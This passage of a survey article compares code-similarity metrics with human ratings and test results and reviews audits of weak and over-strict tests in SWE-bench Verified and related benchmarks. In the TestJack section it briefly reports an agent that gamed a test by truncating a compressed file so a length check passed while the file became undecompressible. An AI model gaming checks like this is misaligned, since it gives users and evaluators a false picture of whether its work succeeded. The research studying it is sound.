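|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of five models | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Individual scripts | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Edit similarity here is one minus the number of single-character edits between the two programs, divided by the length of the longer one.

The gap probably has another cause besides averaging. Only 90 of the 150 scripts produced a simulation for the raters to watch. Gemini 2.5 Pro's simulations were good, but it produced only 11, which gave it the lowest average. So the model averages partly measure how many scripts ran, while the figures for individual scripts compare only scripts that ran. The study advises against using such metrics on small test sets.

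### The JetBrains study

In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev and colleagues studied when a higher metric score means that people would prefer one model's code to another's. They used two sets of Python tasks. CoNaLa consists of questions from Stack Overflow, usually with one-line solutions. Hearthstone consists of cards from a digital card game, and the model has to write a class describing each card to a simulator. These classes are longer, but nearly all have the same outline.

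Developers rated each snippet from 0 ("not at all helpful") to 4 ("very helpful"), without knowing whether a model or a person had written it. For CoNaLa, 16 developers rated the output of five models on 472 questions. For Hearthstone, four raters marked all the output of two models on 66 cards. These are the CoNaLa results, with all scores and ratings on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | BLEU | ChrF | CodeBLEU | RUBY | Human rating |
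|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa baseline | 12.4 | 17.5 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 8.7 |
| tranX | 28.6 | 28.3 | 33.0 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| tranX with extra training data | 31.5 | 31.1 | 34.1 | 44.8 | 35.2 |
| The same, choosing among its best attempts | 33.1 | 32.7 | 34.3 | 46.3 | 40.1 |
| Codex | 33.0 | 42.8 | 46.6 | 57.7 | 59.9 |
| Correlation with the human rating | 0.85 | 0.996 | 0.89 | 0.86 | |

The last row is Pearson's correlation, calculated from the five rows above it. BLEU gives almost the same score to the best tranX model (33.1) and Codex (33.0), although people rated them 40 and 60. BLEU's correlation is still 0.85, mostly because the baseline is much worse than the rest on both BLEU and the human ratings.

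The tie likely arose because the tranX models had trained on CoNaLa and learned how its solutions are usually written, while Codex saw only three examples. A general-purpose model may solve the task in a different style and so score lower on similarity to the reference.

CodeBLEU and RUBY separate Codex from the other models but are less reliable at distinguishing the lower-rated ones. The three tranX models have CodeBLEU scores of 33.0, 34.1 and 34.3, which are too close to rank them, though people rated them 27, 35 and 40. The baseline and the first tranX model both have a RUBY score of 43, though people rated the tranX model three times as high as the baseline.

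### Synthetic models and disagreement with people

Five models give only ten pairs to compare, so Evtikhiev and colleagues created synthetic models. They made slightly better versions of a model by replacing the worst-rated 1% to 30% of its snippets with the best-rated snippets from other models, and slightly worse versions by doing the reverse. This produced 3,321 pairs of real or synthetic models for CoNaLa and 435 for Hearthstone, without any new ratings.

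For each pair of models, they ran a paired bootstrap test, which draws a new set of test tasks at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and compares the models again. They did this 1,000 times and counted the difference as significant if the same model won at least 95% of the time. They ran the test once with the metric's scores and once with the human ratings. The metric's result counted as disagreeing with the human ratings if only one of the two tests found a significant difference, or if a different model won in each.

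| Metric | Disagreement, CoNaLa one-liners | Disagreement, Hearthstone classes |
|---|---|---|
| ChrF | 8.5% | 28.3% |
| ROUGE-L | 10.7% | 20.9% |
| METEOR | 14.2% | 42.1% |
| CodeBLEU | 16.5% | 62.5% |
| BLEU | 18.0% | 45.1% |
| RUBY | 19.2% | 33.6% |

None of the metrics stays under 5%. ChrF, which compares runs of characters, does best on one-liners, and ROUGE-L does best on classes. CodeBLEU and RUBY have little structure to compare in a single line, but CodeBLEU does even worse on whole classes.

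CodeBLEU disagreed with human ratings on 62.5% of the 435 Hearthstone model pairs, almost always because it missed a difference. In 356 pairs the CodeBLEU scores did not differ significantly, but in three quarters of those the human ratings did. In the other 79 pairs, CodeBLEU disagreed with the ratings only about five times. So CodeBLEU hardly ever favored the wrong model, but it usually didn't separate the two. BLEU scores differed significantly in 269 pairs, and human ratings disagreed with about 60 of those results (22%).

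The synthetic models also bias the comparison, because Evtikhiev and colleagues built them from the same human ratings they used as ground truth. A model and its improved version therefore differ in human score by design, while their code may differ very little. When the classes all share one outline, the similarity scores barely change. On the only pair of real Hearthstone models, CodeBLEU matched the human ratings better than BLEU did. People rated the two models 65.5 and 68.2, too close to tell apart, and CodeBLEU, ChrF and RUBY did not separate them either. Their BLEU scores differed by 5.3 points, which was statistically significant.

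### How large a gap has to be

The disagreement rate depends on how far apart two models score. For CoNaLa, it breaks down as follows:

| Gap between the two models' scores | BLEU | CodeBLEU | RUBY | ChrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | 85.5% | 80.9% | 85.9% | 64.7% |
| Significant, under 2 points | 2.7% | 6.0% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Significant, 2 to 5 points | 15.1% | 9.4% | 21.0% | 16.2% |
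| Significant, 5 to 10 points | 12.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| Significant, 10 points or more | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rates for gaps under two points look low only because most of the pairs with such small gaps are in the first row.

Evtikhiev and colleagues conclude that when two models' scores differ by less than five points on CoNaLa, or less than two on Hearthstone, we can't say with 95% certainty that people would prefer the higher-scoring model. They advise against claiming an improvement of under two points on any data set, even if it is statistically significant. At the time, papers often announced a new best model based on a gain of one BLEU point.

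These are minimum gaps, and for BLEU they are too low. BLEU still disagreed with people on 12% of the CoNaLa pairs that were five to ten points apart. On Hearthstone, it disagreed on 27% of the pairs that were at least four points apart. The thresholds are also based on a handful of models from 2022 or earlier that wrote Python, and another data set could need a wider gap. The CodeBLEU scores of the ten models in the PhySimCode benchmark span only 5.4 points, so the five-point rule would separate hardly any of them.

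Despite these results, Evtikhiev and colleagues see a use for similarity metrics in new domains without tests, for weak models, and for distinguishing nearly correct code from useless code. The argument about weak models matters less now that models have improved. The Scenic study supports using the metrics in new domains, because compiling a script was easy but people had to check that it showed the right scene. Whether similarity can identify incorrect but useful code depends on what people want from code, and the studies measured this in different ways.

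### What the raters were asked

Only the top mark on Tran and colleagues' scale measures correctness. It means that the translation does the same as the human port, while the lower marks depend on whether the developer would bother to fix it. Evtikhiev and colleagues' scale is similar, with marks based on how much the snippet would have to change. Ren and colleagues asked for a mark between "very bad" and "very good". A near copy with one wrong operator could reasonably get a good mark on all three scales, because the error takes seconds to fix. A high correlation with these ratings is therefore evidence that a metric tracks usefulness or ease of repair, but much weaker evidence that it tracks functional correctness.

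Dibia and colleagues asked programmers to rate generated code separately for accuracy, value as a starting point, and the effort needed to repair it. The programmers judged whether the code was equivalent to the reference before learning which program the model had written. Value ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with low repair effort and 0.87 with perceived accuracy. Dibia and colleagues conclude that saving effort matters at least as much to programmers as correctness. However, the programmers answered the value and effort questions one after the other, which may have made those answers more similar, and nobody measured how long repairs took.

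They then compared three automatic measures with the ratings, program by program:

- Passing the tests had a correlation of 0.66 with perceived accuracy and 0.62 with both value and low effort.
- Edit similarity had a correlation of 0.48 with both value and low effort.
- BLEU had the lowest correlation with value, at 0.36.

Passing the tests predicted programmers' effort better than edit similarity did, even though edit similarity counts the changes that would turn the candidate into the reference. One reason may be that programmers repair code by the shortest route to a working program, which may not resemble the reference. A program that passes also needs no repair, however much it differs from the reference.

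Similarity does add something for programs that fail. Failing programs with low edit similarity mostly got low ratings for value, while those with high edit similarity got ratings all over the scale. Dibia and colleagues therefore tried a combined score:

```
combined = min(1, pass + edit similarity)      (pass is 1 or 0)
```

The combined score gives 1 to any program that passes the tests and gives a failing program its edit similarity. Its correlation with value was 0.70, about 14% higher than that of passing the tests alone. On the list task, candidate B would get 1 and candidate A, with one wrong character in 108, would get 0.99. Such close scores seem reasonable for a programmer who will read and fix the code, but not for one who will run it without checking.

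### How well raters agree

Raters often disagree. In Dibia and colleagues' study, two programmers usually rated each program. They gave identical ratings in half the cases and were within one point of each other in three quarters, with an average difference of 0.89 on a five-point scale. This noise limits how high any metric's correlation with the ratings can be, because no metric can predict whether a particular programmer will rate generously.

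Averaging over more raters makes human ratings less noisy. *David vs. Goliath* reports a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, of 0.87 to 0.90. Alpha rises with the number of raters, so eleven raters can reach 0.90 even if their marks correlate at only about 0.44 with one another. The usual correction for noise divides a metric's correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With an alpha of 0.87, this would raise BLEU's correlation on individual Scenic scripts from 0.25 to only 0.27, so noisy ratings don't explain why it is so low.

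Pooling the ratings can also hide disagreement. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), on LLM judges for software engineering, points out that on disputed items an automatic evaluator can agree with the majority more closely than the human raters agree with one another. Suppose two of three people say a program is good and the third disagrees. An evaluator that also says the program is good agrees fully with the majority, but only one of the three possible pairs of raters agrees. The evaluator therefore gets a higher agreement score than the raters, although it only gave the same answer as two of them. The same caution applies to claims that LLM judges agree well with human scores.

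### Reading code and running it

Raters can also agree with each other and still be wrong. *SCCGBench* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,135 Python functions from real projects, each of which calls a web service, for example to fetch the weather. A model gets a short description of the goal and writes the function. The benchmark then runs the function with a substitute for the network library, which records the request without sending it. The request counts as a hit if it has the right host (the service's address), the right endpoint (the path to the function at that address) and the right HTTP method (such as GET or POST).

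Wang and colleagues asked two annotators to judge by eye whether each of 100 generated programs could run successfully. The annotators' answers matched the automatic result only 55% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.05, which implies that guessing would have matched about 53% of the time. The annotators were highly consistent with each other, however, and tended to accept code that looked complete.

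Annotators agreed with the automatic result much more closely when they were asked narrower questions. When they checked the host, the endpoint and the method separately, kappa was between 0.86 and 1.

Web requests are especially hard to judge by reading, because a wrong address looks as plausible as a right one. Short Python functions are easier to judge, and the programmers in Dibia and colleagues' study could also see the reference and the tests. Even so, their judgments of accuracy had a correlation of only 0.66 with the test results, after the removal of three participants who answered quickly and did worse than chance. When raters score code by reading it, a metric that rewards plausible-looking code may agree with them partly because its scores have the same errors.

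In *SCCGBench*, the highest CodeBLEU score, 28.2, went to a simple baseline that copies the function whose description is most similar to the new task, but none of its 612 requests was a hit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the six language models, had a CodeBLEU score of 25.2 and a hit rate of 3.8%. The six models ranked in nearly the same order by CodeBLEU as by hit rate.

### Ratings of newer models

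Few human studies of these metrics cover recent models. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which combines automated tests with code reviews by volunteer developers, notes that little research involves human experts judging code from LLMs. *David vs. Goliath* is the most detailed recent study, but newer models have overtaken the ones it covers, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. It doesn't include CodeBLEU or RUBY, so the human evidence on them comes mostly from models of 2022 or earlier.

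The study tested a new metric that combines edit similarity with the share of scripts that compile. Its Spearman's correlation with the experts' ratings of five models was 0.9, the highest of any measure. Its ranking differed from the experts' only in placing the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, above Claude Sonnet 4. The small model's scripts compiled more often, but their scenes frequently left out things the description had asked for.

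*Beyond Text Matching* (2026) compares metrics with expert ratings in binary reverse engineering, which means understanding a compiled program without its source code. Depending on the task and the type of correlation coefficient, correlations with the ratings ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 for BLEU and from 0.20 to 0.53 for CrystalBLEU. ChrF++, a variant of ChrF that also compares whole words, did better, at 0.29 to 0.65. ChrF also came first on CoNaLa and on the individual Scenic scripts, so comparing characters has agreed more closely with human ratings than the more elaborate metrics designed for code.

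## Studies that compare similarity scores with test results

Several studies have given generated programs similarity scores, run tests on the same programs, and checked whether those that pass score higher than those that fail. Raters who judge code by reading it may accept programs that look complete but don't work. Test results don't depend on how the code looks, though weak tests pass some wrong programs.

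Chen and colleagues compared BLEU scores with test results early on, when they introduced HumanEval in 2021. They calculated BLEU for every program their largest Codex model wrote, and plotted the scores of correct and wrong programs for four randomly chosen tasks. The scores overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

The task, reference program and model are the same within each plot, so only the candidate can change the score. This is a hard test for BLEU, and it is the one that matters to someone choosing between several answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues did not measure the overlap, and Codex is long out of date, but later studies have quantified the comparison.

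### Turning binaries back into source code

A compiler turns source code into machine instructions, and a decompiler tries to reverse the process. Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, tested whether similarity scores predict that decompiled code works. They used LLM Compiler, a model from Meta that translates assembly (machine instructions in readable form) into LLVM code, an intermediate language used by compilers. The experiment had four steps:

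1. A tool called Csmith generated 1,024 random C programs. Each one computes a checksum, a number that depends on the values calculated along the way.
2. A compiler turned each program into assembly twice, once without optimization (O0) and once with heavy optimization (O3).
3. LLM Compiler translated the assembly into LLVM code.
4. The compiler turned that code back into assembly, and the researchers ran it.

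A translation counts as correct if it produces the original checksum, so nobody has to write tests. LLM Compiler succeeded on 33% of the programs at O0 and 63% at O3. The similarity metrics compared the assembly from step 4 with that from step 2, leaving out translations that didn't compile. The table shows the average scores and the point-biserial correlation, which is Pearson's coefficient when one of the two variables can only be 0 (fail) or 1 (pass).

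| Setting | Metric | Average score, correct | Average score, wrong | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O0 | BLEU, single tokens only | 0.81 | 0.84 | -0.13 |
| O0 | BLEU | 0.77 | 0.77 | -0.03 |
| O0 | CodeBLEU | 0.84 | 0.85 | -0.05 |
| O3 | BLEU, single tokens only | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| O3 | BLEU | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| O3 | CodeBLEU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Näumann and colleagues summarize these results as a correlation between BLEU and correctness of -0.127 to 0.354, but the 0.354 is for CodeBLEU, and plain BLEU never exceeds 0.18. Even 0.354 is modest. If the scores of correct and wrong programs each followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen correct program would outscore a randomly chosen wrong one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

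A decompiler can fail this way by misreading the assembly instruction `lea`, which calculates a memory address, as an instruction to load the value stored there. The error changes only one instruction in a long program but can make every later value wrong. Conversely, the compiler in step 4 may optimize a correct translation into quite different assembly.

The experiment ran one model once, on random programs that don't look much like code people write. It also left out translations that don't compile, which makes the test harder for the metrics because those are the most obvious failures. Leaving them out seems fair, since a compiler already catches them.

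### Concurrent programs

A concurrent program runs several threads, which are sequences of instructions that overlap in time. If two threads add 1 to a shared counter at the same moment, one of the additions can get lost. In Java, the keyword `synchronized` can prevent this by letting only one thread run the protected code at a time. Leaving out the keyword removes a single token, so a similarity score would hardly change.

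Ordinary tests can miss such a bug too, because it appears only when the threads happen to run in a certain order. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, therefore used a model checker, a tool that works through the possible orders, up to a limit. A program passes if it compiles, uses more than one thread and triggers no errors such as a deadlock, in which threads wait for each other forever. The benchmark has 115 Java tasks, and 23 models attempted them. These are five of the models, with one attempt per task:

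| Model | Tasks passed | Average CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 0.576 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.6% | 0.514 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 41.7% | 0.458 |
| Zephyr 7B | 3.5% | 0.531 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.6% | 0.503 |

Zephyr failed almost every task but scored higher on CodeBLEU than Llama 3.3, which passed about half. Most of Zephyr's and Mistral's failures were code that didn't compile. CodeBLEU doesn't directly detect compilation errors, because its parser returns a tree even for broken code.

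Huang and colleagues scored individual programs with CodeBLEU and found a median of 0.536 among the correct ones. The scores of wrong programs overlapped heavily with these, and some were higher. The average score for passing programs was almost the same as the average for all programs.

Some of the checker's verdicts are wrong. Huang and colleagues read 115 of the 829 passing programs and found that nine were incorrect. In one of these, each thread worked on its own copy of an object, so the threads never interacted and the checker found no error. Huang and colleagues also counted a program as failing if the checker crashed, which may have failed some correct programs. Such errors weaken any correlation a little, but they can't explain how a model that passes 3.5% of tasks gets one of the higher similarity scores.

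### Averages over models

The results in *PROBE* look better for CodeBLEU. Six models solved 1,651 programming-contest problems, with five attempts per problem in each language. For references, the researchers used up to 250 correct human solutions per problem and language. They concluded that CodeBLEU is broadly in line with functional correctness at the level of models. They gave no coefficient, but their published averages allow a check:

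| Model | Tests passed, Python | CodeBLEU, Python | Tests passed, Java | CodeBLEU, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 0.58 | 69% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57% | 0.57 | 59% | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44% | 0.46 | 43% | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41% | 0.49 | 41% | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38% | 0.49 | 35% | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 36% | 0.43 | 36% | 0.56 |

Across the six models, the Pearson correlation between CodeBLEU and test results is 0.90 for Python, 0.91 for Java, 0.94 for C and 0.95 for C++. These correlations are high, but six models is a small sample. CodeBLEU mainly separates the two commercial models from the four smaller ones. It doesn't separate the commercial models from each other, although GPT-4.1 mini passes at least 10 percentage points more of the tests than the other in both languages.

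In another experiment, PROBE gave the models error messages and up to two chances to revise their code. This raised pass@1 by 0.05 on average, mostly by removing compile errors, but CodeBLEU changed so little that the paper leaves out those scores. A missing import can stop a program from running, but adding it changes only one line of the text that CodeBLEU compares.

### Why PROBE and CONCUR can both be right

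The findings of PROBE and CONCUR are compatible, because average similarity scores can track average test results even when the scores of individual programs are almost unrelated to whether they pass. The three made-up systems with human ratings showed the same pattern, with a correlation of 1 across their averages and 0 within each system. PROBE bases its conclusion on averages, while CONCUR relies mostly on individual programs. CONCUR's averages also line up, though less closely, with a Pearson correlation of 0.72 between CodeBLEU and the pass rate across its 23 models.

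Average similarity scores and pass rates probably agree because a weak model breaks off early, uses odd structures and calls the wrong functions, which lowers both its pass rate and its similarity to human code. The average similarity score then reflects the model's general competence, while the score of one program is too noisy to show whether it contains a particular bug.

### Vectors and editing effort

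*On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024) covers both levels in a study of ten models. It tests whether CodeBERTScore, which compares tokens by learned vectors, does better than exact matching. The models, which included GPT-4 and several open models of the time, wrote solutions to the 164 HumanEval tasks and 257 MBPP tasks.

For individual programs, the correlation between CodeBERTScore and passing the tests was only 0.16. By the same bell-curve estimate as before, a passing program would outscore a failing one about 59% of the time. Each model's average CodeBERTScore correlated more strongly with its pass rate, at 0.52 on HumanEval and 0.83 on MBPP. For average CodeBLEU, the correlations were higher, at 0.97 and 0.92. Naik gives no figure for CodeBLEU on individual programs.

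CodeBERTScore correlated much more strongly with edit similarity (Spearman's correlation of 0.89), the character-based measure that Dibia and colleagues had used to approximate editing effort. Naik concludes that CodeBERTScore is a poor measure of correctness but might serve as a measure of editing effort.

That second conclusion needs care, because nobody in the study edited any code. Edit similarity is also a similarity metric, computed against the same reference program, so the result shows that two similarity metrics agree. Dibia and colleagues asked programmers about effort, and their answers had a correlation of 0.48 with edit similarity. CodeBERTScore's correlation with real effort could well be about that strong, but it is unlikely to be as high as 0.89.

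Naik also renamed variables and functions, which doesn't change what a program does. Renaming the candidate's variables lowered the average CodeBERTScore from 0.879 to 0.847 and hardly changed the programs' ranking. A metric should tolerate harmless changes, but Naik didn't test whether changes that break a program lower the score. Such changes barely lowered it for the broken near copies that Dristi and Dwyer used with LoCaL.

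### Code translation

Even average similarity scores and test results can disagree when the systems being compared are of different kinds. Fan and colleagues compared learning-based code translation methods, which use small models trained specifically for translation, with LLM-based methods, which use a general model, sometimes with extra steps. CodeBLEU ranked these methods differently from computational accuracy, the share of translations that pass all the tests.

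On one benchmark, UniTrans, an LLM-based method that tests and repairs its own output, got 94.4% of its translations right. Two learning-based methods, VIM-PT and StructCoder, got 34.3% and 19.3% right, and fewer than a quarter of StructCoder's translations compiled. But both had CodeBLEU scores close to that of UniTrans, and almost every method in the study averaged above 70 out of 100 on CodeBLEU.

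A likely reason is that the learning-based methods had learned the style of the reference programs. Fan and colleagues had trained VIM-PT and StructCoder on pairs of programs from the same website that supplied the benchmarks, after removing any programs that also appeared in the benchmarks. The tranX models in the JetBrains study seem to have benefited similarly from familiarity with CoNaLa.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper reversal for translation from C++ to Java. Its system, Multisage, gives an LLM a summary of the source program, notes on the libraries it calls and some tests. TransCoder and TransCoder-IR are older models built for translation.

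| System | Tasks solved | CodeBLEU (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| TransCoder | 21% | 61 |
| TransCoder-IR | 45% | 56 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 47% | 31 |
| StarCoder2-15B with Multisage | 71% | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with Multisage | 96% | 52 |

TransCoder solves the fewest tasks but has the highest CodeBLEU score. Among the study's seven general LLMs, with ordinary prompting, CodeBLEU and the success rate have a correlation of 0.99. CodeBLEU therefore seems to work very well when only LLMs are compared, but adding the older translators reverses that conclusion. The older systems' scores call for some caution, because the study repeats the same figures alongside a second experiment, on Java to Python.

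Fan and colleagues also compared passing and failing translations within each method. Passing translations averaged 16 to 28 points higher on CodeBLEU than failing ones for learning-based methods, and 10 to 13 points higher for LLM-based methods. This is better evidence for CodeBLEU on individual programs than the other studies offer. Translation may suit the metric because the source program fixes most of the structure, which leaves less room for a correct but unusual solution. The smaller gap for LLM-based methods fits this explanation, since these methods more often produce correct translations that don't follow the source line by line.

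### What moves the correlation

**Task length and difficulty.** The researchers behind PROBE sorted their problems into four levels by the size and complexity of the human solutions. Both the pass rate and CodeBLEU fall steeply from level to level:

| Difficulty | Problems | pass@1, average of six models | CodeBLEU, Python | CodeBLEU, C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (easiest) | 796 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
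| 1 | 520 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 261 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 3 (hardest) | 74 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

If a study pools easy and hard tasks, a high CodeBLEU score predicts a pass partly because it indicates an easy task. The length of the reference program would give much the same information. Task difficulty may explain some of the gap that Fan and colleagues found between passing and failing translations, since they didn't compare translations of the same function. Chen and colleagues plotted each task separately, which removes this effect, and found heavy overlap between the scores of passing and failing programs.

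Length can also raise the scores of wrong programs. At O0, the wrong programs in Näumann and colleagues' study scored slightly higher than the correct ones on single tokens. One possible reason is that unoptimized assembly repeats the same few instructions. A longer program has more chance matches and more places for an error.

**Number of references.** PROBE suggests that its CodeBLEU scores are highest for C++ because C++ has the most reference solutions. More references should raise the correlation with correctness, since a correct program with an unusual structure is more likely to resemble one of them, but incorrect programs are also more likely to resemble one. None of these studies scored the same programs with both few and many references, so the size of the effect is unknown.

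**Language.** CodeBLEU doesn't show which language a model handles better. GPT-4.1 mini passes 70% of the tests in Python and 68% in C++, but its CodeBLEU is 0.58 in Python and 0.65 in C++. All six models in PROBE have higher CodeBLEU scores in C++ than in Python, and none passes more tests in C++. The range of scores also depends on the language. In C, the six models' CodeBLEU scores lie between 0.53 and 0.57, while they pass between 30% and 65% of the tests. Compiler settings can matter as much as the language. For the same 1,024 C programs, CodeBLEU's correlation with correctness was -0.05 at optimization level O0 and 0.35 at O3.

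**Spread of model quality.** A few very weak or very strong models can produce most of a high correlation. The table shows what happens to the correlation between average CodeBLEU and correctness when they are left out:

| Study | All models | Models left out | Remaining models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCUR | 0.72 (23 models) | the four strongest | 0.45 |
| Naik, MBPP | 0.92 (10 models) | two that solve under 3% of tasks | 0.66 |
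| PROBE, Python | 0.90 (6 models) | the two commercial models | 0.32 |

The last figure rests on only four models, but all three fall in the same way. Researchers usually want to compare a new method with a close competitor, or two versions of the same model, and the correlation is weakest for these comparisons.

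## Audits of the tests and of code that passed them

Comparing similarity scores with test results makes sense only if the tests are right. Weak tests let wrong programs pass. For example, candidate A passes a test whose input is a list of equal items. Overly strict tests fail correct programs, usually because they check a detail that isn't in the task description. They can also make a similarity metric look better than it is, because a program that copies the reference's details is more likely to pass and also scores higher for similarity.

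### Wrong programs that pass

Researchers find weak tests by adding more tests. The best-known early example is EvalPlus, from the 2023 paper *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*. It used an LLM to write new inputs for short Python functions, then altered those inputs to make more, producing about 80 times as many tests. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the resulting drop in pass rates on HumanEval and MBPP at 15% to 20%.

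New test inputs are easy to write for a function like `largest`, but in a repository task, a test has to exercise the right part of a large project. The developers' own tests usually check only the symptom they were fixing. In one task from Django, a Python web framework, the fix changes the output format of the `escape` function. Another function, `urlize`, reads that output, so it has to change too. One agent updated only `escape` and passed, because no test covered the effect on `urlize`.

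Li and colleagues looked for such gaps in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human experts had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. They made small wrong changes to each reference patch and ran the benchmark's tests on them. For 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one wrong variant passed all the tests. Mechanical single edits, the kind that produced LoCaL's mutants, passed on only 50 tasks, while variants that an LLM wrote to look like plausible mistakes passed on 380. The LLM had seen the tests and been told to get past them, so 77% is not the chance that an ordinary wrong patch passes.

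Mechanical edits may pass the tests more often than that count suggests. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) injected 1,962 small bugs into code that had passed the benchmark's tests, and the tests caught 77.1% of them. Li and colleagues discarded edits that an LLM judged harmless, which may explain part of the difference.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, measured how weak tests affect a leaderboard. They ran 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified against a strengthened set of tests, which rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In one task, 25 patches sent a database password to another program without first converting it to text, an error the old tests missed because they used only text passwords. Yu and colleagues read 100 of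 the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others.

SWE-Bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark that covers several programming languages, did not have better tests than SWE-bench Verified. On 150 of its tasks, the new tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong depend heavily on how researchers choose the patches and write the tests. *UTBoost* (2025) found that 92 of 584 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified (15.7%) were wrong. Yu and colleagues later ran UTBoost's tests on their own 11,041 patches, and only 105 (about 1%) failed. UTBoost had strengthened the tests for only ten of the 500 tasks, so the 15.7% probably comes from a selective pool of patches.

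### What a new test may demand

The obvious source of the expected result for a new test is the reference program, but then any difference from the reference can look like a bug. The list task, for example, doesn't specify what should happen with an empty list. The reference stops with Python's `IndexError` and candidate B stops with a `ValueError`, so a test written from the reference alone might require an `IndexError` and fail B.

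Yu and colleagues checked their new tests by hand, found this kind of fault in 53 of the 500 tasks, and corrected those tests. If they had not strengthened the tests for those 53 tasks, the number of rejected patches would have fallen to 1,683, or 15.2%.

Li and colleagues automated more of the filtering. They rewrote each reference patch without changing its behavior, for example by renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and discarded any new test that failed on a rewritten version. An LLM then removed tests that still seemed to depend on the reference's details. With the remaining 1,014 tests, the scores of the top ten agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%. Yu and colleagues found a much larger drop, though the two studies also used different agents and strengthened the tests for different numbers of tasks.

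In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead wrote tests from the task description and used the reference only to check them. An LLM agent lists what the description requires, reads the patch for possible violations and writes a test for each one. The test counts only if the reference passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent then uses the description to decide whether the task requires the tested behaviour.

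Yao and colleagues applied this to five repository and long-task benchmarks, three of them built to avoid weak tests, with recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They rejected 1,545 of the 4,487 passing attempts (34.4%), which lowered the success rate across all attempts from 50.6% to 33.2%.

Some of these attempts gamed the tests. In one task, a compressed file had to be smaller than another, and the official test compared only the two lengths. The agent's code cut bytes off the end of the file when it was too long, which passed the test but left a file that no program could decompress.

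Other cases are more open to argument. One task asked for assignment to list slices with a negative step, such as `a[::-1] = [50, 30, 10]`. The patch copied items one at a time, so when `a` was `[10, 20, 30]`, `a[::-1] = a` overwrote the last item before reading it and gave `[10, 20, 10]` instead of `[30, 20, 10]`. This is a real bug, but the description never mentions assigning a list to itself. The 34.4% therefore depends partly on an LLM's reading of what each description implies. Human reviewers also find this hard to judge. In an earlier study that Yao and colleagues cite, reviewers could confirm as wrong only 28.6% of the agent patches they examined that behaved differently from the reference.

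### Correct programs that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of tests that are too strict. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, with three experts reviewing each of 1,699 candidate tasks. In February 2026 it went back to the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

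| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand specific implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 49 tasks in the first row include one from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The description asks for type hints to appear in diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct solution without a function of that name fails with an import error. A task from the mathematics library sympy has the fault in the second row. The developers' change fixed three problems with one function, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

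The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. This is a minimum, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Over-strict tests are probably rarer among those 362, because o3 solved them reliably, but weak tests could be just as common.

Brand and Denain (2025) had earlier estimated a lower share of flawed tasks, 5% to 10%, in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions had solved and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved gives 10%.

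Applying Brand and Denain's 35% to OpenAI's 138 tasks gives 48 flawed tasks, or 9.7% of the benchmark, which is almost exactly the top of their range. The gap between the two estimates therefore comes from how many hard tasks the reviewers judged flawed. OpenAI used more reviewers per task, and more reviewers will usually find more faults. The estimate also depends on how much a programmer should infer from a project's conventions. Brand and Denain judged strictly to get an upper bound, and say that allowing for such conventions would move the estimate towards 5%.

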